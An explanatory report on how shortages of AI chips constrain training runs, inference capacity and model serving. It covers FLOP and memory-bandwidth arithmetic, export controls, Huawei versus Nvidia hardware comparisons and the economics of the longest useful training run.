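# How a shortage of AI chips limits training, speed and the number of running models

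## What AI chips are used for and what it means for them to be scarce

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips made to render video games. Google designs TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei designs Ascend. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use these chips to train models, to test new methods, and to run finished models for the people and programs that use them.

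Demand for chips for all of these uses has grown beyond what factories can make. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the bottleneck on AI growth: "Right now, again, it's chips." Chinese developers have faced a shortage for a different reason since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. A developer short of chips can still build AI. What it loses depends on which work it cuts and why it lacks chips.

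### Arithmetic, memory and tokens

Engineers measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single multiplication or addition) and rate a chip by how many it can do per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design and the usual standard of comparison, has a rated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format long common in training. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles the rate, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Real work never reaches the rated peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A chip's utilisation is the share of its rated peak that goes to useful work on the model.

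Memory causes much of that waiting. Each accelerator carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies packed next to the calculating die and is the most expensive part of the chip. Its capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip. Its bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and the calculating units, often determines how fast a trained model can produce text.

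A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. It processes text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. This repeats across trillions of tokens. During inference, the parameters stay fixed while the model processes a request and generates an answer one token at a time.

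Training and inference put different loads on a data centre. Training a leading model is one continuous job that can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Inference consists of many small jobs and peaks when people are awake. In *What is the AI compute crunch*, a spring 2026 interview in Scientific American, the policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that if ten times as many users each use a model ten times as heavily, inference needs close to a hundred times the compute.

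### How much calculation a training run takes

A simple rule gives the size of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. Learning from the error takes about four more FLOP, two to trace the error back through the network's layers and two to work out how each parameter should change. Inference needs only the prediction, so it takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token.

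The word "active" matters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token, in prediction or in learning, so they add nothing to the count. They still take up memory, since the next token may need them.

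Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for any one token, on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so the run would take about 174,000 chip-days, or a little over 17 days on 10,000 chips. If all one trillion parameters were active, training on the same text would take twenty times as much computation, or most of a year on the same 10,000 chips.

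At one byte per parameter, the same model takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing a single copy takes at least 13 chips. Serving users takes two FLOP per active parameter for each token, while training takes six. Serving therefore uses as much compute as training did once the model has processed 60 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the calculation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also undercounts reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The rule measures only the amount of calculation, and two runs that use the same amount can produce models of quite different quality.

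### Three uses that compete for the same chips

A developer uses its chips for experiments, for the final training run that produces the model it releases, and for serving users. In the experiments, researchers test data, designs and training methods, mostly at smaller scale. The final run is probably the smallest of the three uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, research and development had the larger share, and most of that share went to experiments. If experiments also took most of the research compute in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year (own arithmetic). Heim, also relying on reports, put the research share at "something like 60 percent". These figures are unaudited and mostly concern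 one company.

The division matters because a developer can move chips from one use to another. It can protect a final training run by cutting experiments, and users will notice nothing for months, although the next model may be worse. If it cuts the service, it immediately loses revenue and goodwill. CNAS lists the options for a company short of compute: tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models, or a lower-quality product. OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, in March 2026 to free computing power for other work, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Chips that serve users by day could run experiments at night, but only where the hardware and software suit both jobs.

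### Four kinds of scarcity

When demand for AI chips outgrows supply, a developer's fleet still grows, but more slowly than planned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and the company was still short. Prices are the clearest sign of this scarcity. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but Hindustan Times reported that the rent of an H100 rose by around 30% between November 2025 and the following spring. Supply has lagged partly because suppliers are cautious. The five largest American cloud companies have tripled their capital spending since 2024, while some 50 makers of chips, servers and related equipment have raised theirs by only half. These makers are cautious because their expansion after the pandemic shortage left them with idle factories and heavy losses. A rich buyer can often outbid a poorer one,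 but long-term contracts now tie up so much production that, according to CNAS, extra capacity is sometimes not available at any price.

Export controls make chips scarce even for buyers who can pay. Chinese companies cannot legally receive the best Nvidia chips, and US and allied controls also cover high-bandwidth memory and the machines that Chinese industry would need to make substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total compute. But a company that depends on smugglers, or on the next change in the rules, cannot plan a data centre as reliably as one with a supply contract.

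Some developers can get plenty of chips, but only weaker ones, so the number of chips they have is a misleading measure of scarcity. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, so a developer limited to A100s needs about three times the power for the same computation. Older chips do stay useful for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. But a developer that relies on older chips pays more per unit of work and has to link more of them together.

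The sudden loss of chips already in use is the least documented of these situations, so this account rests more on reasoning than on cases. A fire, an attack, a seizure or a cancelled lease could cause it. Leases matter because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. A developer that loses half its chips has to break promises to existing customers the same day, unlike one that keeps its chips but cannot buy more. Training would probably suffer less than serving, since developers save copies of a model's parameters during a run and can resume from the latest one when they find other chips. Finished models also survive as long as a copy of their parameters does.

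These situations can overlap. Chinese developers face legal denial and weaker chips together, and growing demand at home besides.

### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. It estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that roughly 16 million of them were running. The second figure assumes that a chip takes a quarter of a year to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million, a little under two fifths of the running total (own arithmetic), so most of the world's AI compute is outside the labs that complain most about a shortage.

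Epoch AI estimated that global AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for that factor. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The two figures differ mainly because they cover different periods, and only partly because one describes the total stock of chips and the other describes new sales. Epoch AI fitted the 3.3 to quarterly sales as well, as the method statement in Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, shows. The higher figure includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of growth at 6 times followed by two at 2.5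 averages out at about 3.3 times a year (own arithmetic). The distinction between stock and sales still matters for reading the trend. After a boom, the total stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because recent shipments are large compared with everything installed before them.

For now, 2.5 is the better guide. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia's next results give some support to that explanation. Its new Rubin generation, which had brought in no revenue by July, brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Google's chip shipments also support it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of TPUs shipped through Google's design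 partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Arithmetic alone is an incomplete measure of capacity, however. The same page reports that capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long chains of steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

Late in 2026 the tightest physical limits are the factories for memory and for processor dies. SK hynix (2026), one of three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, and it has effectively sold its output through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. SK hynix benefits from saying this, but buyers are acting on it. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through multiyear memory contracts. Processor dies became tight more recently. Epoch AI found that in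 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one chip, but only about 12% of its advanced dies, so they could still outbid phone makers for dies. By May 2026 CNAS ranked dies among the tightest constraints. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, has since announced another die factory, but it will not start volume production until the first half of 2028, according to 张's report on TSMC's October earnings call, *台积电法说会*. The packaging shortage was easing in the spring, though Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* still describes strong demand in October. Electric power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, before chips overtook it, but it has not stopped sites from growing. The record for power capacity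 in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, by one count.

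## Compute density: why many weak chips do not equal a few strong ones

A count of H100-equivalents treats ten chips, each a tenth as fast as an H100, as equal to one H100. This is nearly true for some work but not for much of AI, because a chip must also hold the model, feed it to the calculating units and exchange results with other chips. Compute density is the amount of usable calculation, memory and data movement per chip, per tightly linked group of chips, or per watt.

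The main specifications of a single chip are its peak arithmetic speed, memory size and memory bandwidth, which can vary independently. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same rated peak speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The newer B200 improves on all three.

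The compute density of a group of chips depends on how many of them share fast links. Older Nvidia servers link eight chips, while the NVL72 links 72 in one rack. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) describes such a group as the set of chips across which the links sustain high bandwidth with short, predictable delays. An ordinary data-centre network connects thousands of chips, but they share network cards, and their messages pass through several switches and compete with other traffic.

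Compute per watt matters most at a site with a fixed power supply, because it determines how much work the building can do.

### Arithmetic or data movement

A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, all active and stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100. To write one token for one user, the chip performs 60 billion operations, which take about 0.06 milliseconds at its peak rate. It also has to read all 60 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 18 milliseconds. The token therefore takes about 18 milliseconds, and the calculating units are idle for more than 99% of that time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the time per token, but faster arithmetic would not reduce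 it.

When a chip serves many users together, it reads the parameters once for all of them. With 100 users, the operations take 6 milliseconds and the reading still takes 18, so the chip produces 100 tokens in the time it needed for one. At about 300 users the two times are equal. Beyond that, the operations take longer than the reading, and adding users slows everyone down without producing more tokens per second.

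The chip often runs out of memory before it reaches that point. A model stores intermediate results for each user's text in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The example leaves only 20 gigabytes for these caches, and far fewer than 300 users with long documents would fill that space. The chip also has to read the caches, which adds to the data it moves.

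A prompt's tokens can all pass through the model together, unlike those of an answer as it is being written. A 2,000-token prompt therefore takes 120 milliseconds of arithmetic for the same 18 milliseconds of reading the model's weights from memory. Training also processes long stretches of text at once, so it too depends mainly on arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the same rule to Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, running on an NVL72 rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can move in about 0.9 milliseconds at its combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. If prompts are 8,000 tokens long and the rack processes some prompts while generating answers to others, data movement is the limit up to about 870 simultaneous users. With prompts of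 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users.

Real systems fall short of these figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated bandwidth. This correction cut the predicted output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The bandwidth figure is so low partly because it also reflects the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the simple rule leaves out.

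### What it costs to split a model

The amount of data chips must send one another depends on how a developer divides the work. The arrangement that requires the least communication gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model. Copies that serve different users need to exchange almost nothing, but copies in training must combine their corrections to the parameters at every step. A developer can also put successive layers of the model on successive chips, with each chip passing its intermediate results to the next.

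Splitting the calculation inside a layer puts more load on the links between chips. Each chip produces part of the result, and none can start the next layer until they have combined the parts. Mixture-of-experts models add another exchange, in which tokens are sent to the chips that hold their experts and then back. Xu and colleagues note that this traffic is often uneven, because the choice of experts changes from token to token.

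A hypothetical example shows why this puts weak chips at a disadvantage. Suppose a layer takes 8 milliseconds on one strong chip. Eight such chips take 1.2 milliseconds: 1 for the calculation and 0.2 for the exchange. With 64 chips, the calculation takes only 0.125 milliseconds, but the exchange still takes at least 0.2 because every chip needs the combined result. The total is at least 0.325 milliseconds, so eight times as many chips make the layer less than four times as fast.

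Matching the arithmetic speed of the eight strong chips would take 32 chips that are each a quarter as fast. But if the larger group has to use slower links, and the exchange takes 0.6 milliseconds, it would take about 53 weak chips to finish in the same 1.2 milliseconds, or nearly seven for each strong one. If the exchange alone took 1.2 milliseconds, no number of weak chips would be enough. Good software reduces this effect by having the chips calculate during part of the exchange.

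Many weak chips are at a disadvantage when their work has to finish together. A company with many separate users can run more copies of its model side by side, and its total output grows almost in proportion to its number of chips, as long as each group of chips has enough memory to hold a copy. Weak chips are therefore a better substitute for strong ones in serving many people at moderate speed than in training one large model or answering one person very fast.

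### What Nvidia cut from the H800 and the H20

Two chips that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules show the effect of cutting one dimension at a time. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H800 had the same memory as the H100 and the same arithmetic speed in the number formats that AI uses, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. This cut would not slow a chip working alone, but in the example of the eight strong chips it would lengthen the exchange from 0.2 to 0.45 milliseconds and the whole layer by about a fifth.

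In October 2023 the US government dropped its test of the speed of links between chips and instead limited arithmetic speed, both in total and per unit of die area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links and more and faster memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. It does 16-bit arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed.

On the 30-billion-parameter model, an H20 would generate a token for a single user in 15 milliseconds, faster than the H100's 18. But it would take 0.8 seconds to read the 2,000-token prompt, compared with 0.12 for the H100, and arithmetic would become the limit at about 37 users instead of 300 (own calculation). The H20 is therefore respectable for writing long answers but poor for training, so a single conversion rate into H100s would be wrong for one use or the other.

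### An index of inference capacity

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which takes these differences into account. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP per second. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the users are AI agents. Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Memory matters far more for such requests than for a short question.

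By this measure, a GB300, from the later part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has eight times the capacity of an H200. It has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed, as Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports. Dividing 25 by eight implies that an H200 has about three times the capacity of an H100 (own arithmetic), even though the two chips calculate at the same rate. Memory size can explain much of this difference. A 500-gigabyte model leaves 140 gigabytes for caches on a server with eight H100s and 628 gigabytes on one with eight H200s.

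Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) also uses the index. It estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, counting all chips sold up to each date. Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 provided 73% of modelled inference capacity but 50% of peak arithmetic. Per unit of peak arithmetic, Blackwell chips provided 2.7 times as much inference capacity as the other chips (own calculation).

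That jump is unlikely to repeat soon. In Epoch AI's model, each chip in Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Sales already suggest slower growth, since chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity.

The index estimates what the hardware could do, without accounting for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, Moonshot's much larger successor to K2.6, GB300s delivered about half the predicted throughput. The eightfold gap between GB300s and H200s would remain if H200s also delivered half their predicted throughput, but would shrink to fourfold if they delivered all of it.

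Tests on real machines have so far put the gap higher. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can sustain at an acceptable speed. GB300s supported 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt, compared with 1.4 and 2,600 for H200s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is about 41 times as many per chip and 24 times as many per megawatt (own arithmetic). The gap per megawatt is smaller because each GB300 draws more power. Nvidia attributes the result partly to the links that join 72 chips.

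On another agent benchmark, Nvidia reports that GB300 racks deliver up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200 servers with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. Sellers take "up to" figures from the operating point most favorable to their product, but the difference between the two models has a plausible physical cause. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. The eight chips in an H200 server hold only 1,128 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across two servers and send traffic over the slower network between them. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 800 gigabytes and fit on one server (own arithmetic).

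The big rack's advantage almost disappears with a simpler workload. In Nvidia's table of results from MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, eight-chip B300 servers produced about 8,800 tokens per second per chip with the older model DeepSeek-R1. Racks of GB300s, which use the same generation of silicon, produced about 8,700 (own arithmetic). In Epoch AI's index, however, the rack has 1.9 times the capacity per chip. The two findings are compatible because R1 fits easily on eight B300s and the benchmark's requests do not each contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of context. A denser group of chips helps once the model or its caches outgrow a small server.

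Cheaper storage can make up for some missing memory. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s. Without extra storage, 60% of the prompt-reading work was on text that the system had already processed and then discarded. With a shared flash store for the caches of processed text, the same chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA sells such stores, so the test probably suits its product, but it shows how much a memory shortage can hold back chips that have spare computing power.

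### Do four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip?

According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors at a private meeting that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equated with some 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested this four-to-one ratio with an engineering model. Both the claim and the test are uncertain, because the claim comes from a leak and the test relies more on calculation than on measurement.

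The model compares Nvidia's GB300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a chip due in late 2026, and for training also with the older 910C:

| Use | Ascend chips to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
| Frontier training | 8 to 10 |

The order follows from the limits described above. Writing tokens depends heavily on memory, where the Ascend is relatively strong. Training depends on arithmetic, where the gap is about five to one in the same number format, and on constant data exchange across the whole cluster. For that gap to widen to eight or ten to one, Ascend clusters must lose a further factor of 1.6 to 2 through lower utilisation, failures and restarts (own arithmetic).

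The inference range has some outside support. In a public test of V4 Pro, a GB300 rack processed about 79 billion tokens a day. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham expect DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends to process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day, after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. That makes one GB300 chip worth 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends (own arithmetic). However, this compares a measured figure with a modelled one, and the test favoured Nvidia by using shorter prompts and software tuned for its chips.

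The training range looks too narrow. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need 49 days for the main training run of a model on the scale of Kimi K3, and that the same number of GB300s would need about five. But their range for the Ascends runs from 33 to 146 days, because nobody outside these projects knows how much time such clusters lose. Dividing that range by five days gives a ratio between 7 to 1 and 29 to 1 (own arithmetic). Chinese developers can clearly train large models on domestic chips, as the delivery company Meituan says it did with LongCat 2.0, but how efficiently they do it is much less certain.

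Four to one is thus a fair planning figure for the work DeepSeek seems to have in mind. It applies to serving users and to much of reinforcement learning, which spends most of its time generating attempts. Using it to predict how quickly the same chips could train a frontier model from scratch would be misleading.

### A CloudMatrix 384 against an NVL72

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 fits in one. For the Huawei system, the table shows the ratings of a single 910C multiplied by 384, including the arithmetic speed and memory size that Xu and colleagues list. The Nvidia specifications come from Epoch AI. The Huawei power figure is based on Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate of 23 megawatts for 42 systems. Published power ratings for the NVL72 range from about 120 to 140 kilowatts.

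| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | about 550 | about 130 | 4.2 |

The Huawei system is larger than Nvidia's NVL72 in every respect, but per watt the NVL72 has about two and a half times the 16-bit arithmetic, twice the memory bandwidth and slightly more memory (own calculation). Nvidia's lead in arithmetic grows when a model can use shorter numbers. The NVL72 reaches 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at four bits. Huawei's 910C does not support even the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trains its models, so DeepSeek has had to convert them to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip.

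Electricity may be less of a problem for Huawei than memory. A company with ample power can accept one large system that draws four times as much, but the design also needs 3.7 times as much high-bandwidth memory, which export controls have made scarce in China. Newer chips should reduce the extra energy use. In Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's model, the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, while the 910C uses roughly three times as much.

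Reaching a chip's specified performance also requires software that can use the hardware. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, one for text and one that also reads images, on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to apply twelve patches to the software that connects a common inference program to Huawei's chips. One fault corrupted the output without an error message when the model's layers were split across two groups of chips. To get correct results from the image model, Yu had to switch off two features meant to raise throughput. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported faults that stopped the service until it restarted.

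The machine eventually worked, and the image model scored at least as well as a reference version on two standard tests. Yu did not run a controlled comparison with Nvidia chips, so the study does not measure how much speed was lost. It also covers only one researcher's machine and unusual combinations of features, whereas DeepSeek can assign engineers to the problem and Huawei directly supports DeepSeek's models. Smaller users lack this help, so an Ascend chip is likely to deliver a smaller share of its rated performance for them than for DeepSeek.

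## Training scale: how fewer chips shrink or lengthen a training run

A developer with fewer or weaker chips has to accept a longer training run or a smaller one. One formula gives the terms of that choice:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × share of time running)

Utilisation describes how efficiently the chips work while the run is under way. The share of time running accounts for the hours lost while a fault stops the run and while the chips repeat work the fault destroyed. Half as many chips take twice as long to finish the same run if the other factors don't change. If the developer keeps the original deadline instead, the chips do half the calculation and the model is weaker.

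### A run the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham borrow a figure of 35 trillion tokens from another Chinese model, Meituan's LongCat 2.0. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Six times the parameters times the tokens gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and their own estimate is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵. They then calculate how long the main training run would take on different clusters:

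| Cluster | Duration |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 49 days (range 33 to 146) |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 30 days |
| 50,000 GB300s | about 5 days |

Each of the Ascend clusters needs about 2.4 million chip-days. This means each chip delivers about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, averaged over the whole period, compared with 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for a GB300 (own arithmetic).

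The range for the 50,000 Ascends is wide because it depends on utilisation multiplied by the share of time the cluster runs. If utilisation were 20% instead of 30%, and the cluster ran 40% of the time instead of 75%, the run would take 2.8 times as long (own arithmetic). A developer that has never trained on such a cluster can't know in advance what figures it will get, so it can't promise a release date.

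Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run uses a fifth or less of the compute in a whole development programme. If the share is exactly a fifth, a programme of this size would occupy 50,000 Ascends for about eight months (this report's calculation). Their own estimate is 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

A chip shortage rarely makes a training run impossible. Xu and colleagues separately calculate how many chips are needed to hold a model in memory during training and how many are needed to finish on time. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token. Training has to store several values for each parameter, including its latest correction and a record of earlier ones, which requires the memory of at least 102 H100s. Finishing in 60 days takes 18,478 H100s, close to the more than 16,000 that Meta reported using.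 On 102 chips, the same run would take about thirty years (own arithmetic).

By the same calculation, the 60-day run would take 8,125 B200s or 23,438 Ascend 910Cs. These counts assume the same utilisation for every type of chip, which understates how many Ascends the run would need. If the 910Cs reached only three quarters of the H100's utilisation, the developer would need about 31,000 of them (own arithmetic).

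### The longest useful run

A developer with half the chips could do the same amount of calculation by starting earlier and training for twice as long, but it would be using older methods. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used this trade-off to work out how long a run is worth continuing.

Suppose that a developer has a fixed set of chips and wants to release a model on a certain date. A run of length L does an amount of calculation proportional to L. The developer largely commits itself to a design and a training method at the start, so an earlier start means less efficient ones. If methods improve at a continuous rate g, those available at the start are worth exp(−gL) times those available on the release date. Effective compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, is then proportional to:

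L × exp(−gL)

The slope of this curve is exp(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is positive for runs shorter than 1/g and negative for longer ones, so 1/g is the longest run worth doing.

Epoch AI estimates that methods improve about threefold a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10 per year, and the longest useful run is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. An extra month adds a third more calculation to a three-month run, but the run must start a month earlier, with methods that are about 9% less efficient. At 11 months, an extra month adds only about 9% more calculation, which the loss in efficiency cancels out.

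The following figures compare longer runs with a three-month run on the same chips (own arithmetic):

| Length of run | Calculation | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 11 months | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 6 | 1.5 |
| 24 months | 8 | 1.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few months of extra training, and an 18-month run yields no more effective compute than a six-month one. A developer that loses half its chips before the run starts, and trains for six months instead of three, gets 76% of the effective compute it had planned. Training for 11 months raises that to 88%. If it loses three quarters of its chips, even an 11-month run reaches only 44% of the planned amount (own arithmetic). The developer also has to know about the shortage early enough to start sooner, or the longer run will delay the release.

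Frontier developers may already have used up most of their room to lengthen training runs. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On Epoch AI's trend, a typical frontier run would take about seven months in late 2026, and extending it to 11 months would add only 9% to its effective compute (own arithmetic). A developer whose runs last a month or two would gain much more from extending them.

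The limit is uncertain, mainly because nobody can measure precisely how fast methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that they improve twofold to sixfold a year, which would put the longest useful run at 17 months for a twofold improvement and seven months for a sixfold one (own arithmetic). Sevilla and colleagues originally used a slower rate, from research on image recognition, and warned that progress in language models might be faster.

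Improving hardware is another reason to wait before starting a run. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a developer can buy for a given sum grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Accounting for this as well as improving methods shortens the longest useful run from 11 months to 8.6, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. If export controls cut a developer off from better chips, it has less reason to wait for them and should train for somewhat longer than its competitors.

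Growing budgets shorten the longest useful training run less than first calculated. In the original calculation, a developer that expected more money next year had a strong reason to wait, which cut the limit to 6.5 months. But a developer can also pause a run and resume it on a larger cluster. When Sevilla and colleagues included this option in May 2026, the limit rose to 10.2 months, even with their older growth rates.

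They also point out that a developer that rents chips should wait as long as possible, then rent a very large number for a short time. This depends on finding a large block of spare capacity at the right moment. Few developers could count on that during the 2026 shortage, when long-term contracts had tied up much of the supply.

Few companies choose the length of a run by solving this equation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the model empirically, and a reply to it concedes that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The reply still defends an upper bound of about a year, as long as hardware and methods keep improving at recent rates. That seems fair, since the model is better at ruling out a three-year run than at choosing between five months and eight.

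### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

If time is limited, a developer short of strong chips can add more weak ones. Doubling the number of chips halves the duration, as in the formula, only if utilisation, the share of time the cluster is running and the value of each processed token stay the same. In a large enough cluster, all three change.

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process one batch of text and combine their corrections to the model's parameters. The next step needs the updated parameters, so it can't begin until the chips have finished combining their corrections. The easiest way to use more chips is therefore to process a larger batch in each step. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best correction, but beyond some size the estimate is good enough that more text adds little.

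Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with a formula from earlier research:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale is the batch size at which a training step makes half the maximum progress. Far below it, doubling the batch size almost doubles the progress per step. A developer that starts at the noise scale and triples both its chips and its batch size raises the progress per step from half to three quarters of the maximum, so training becomes only 1.5 times as fast (own arithmetic).

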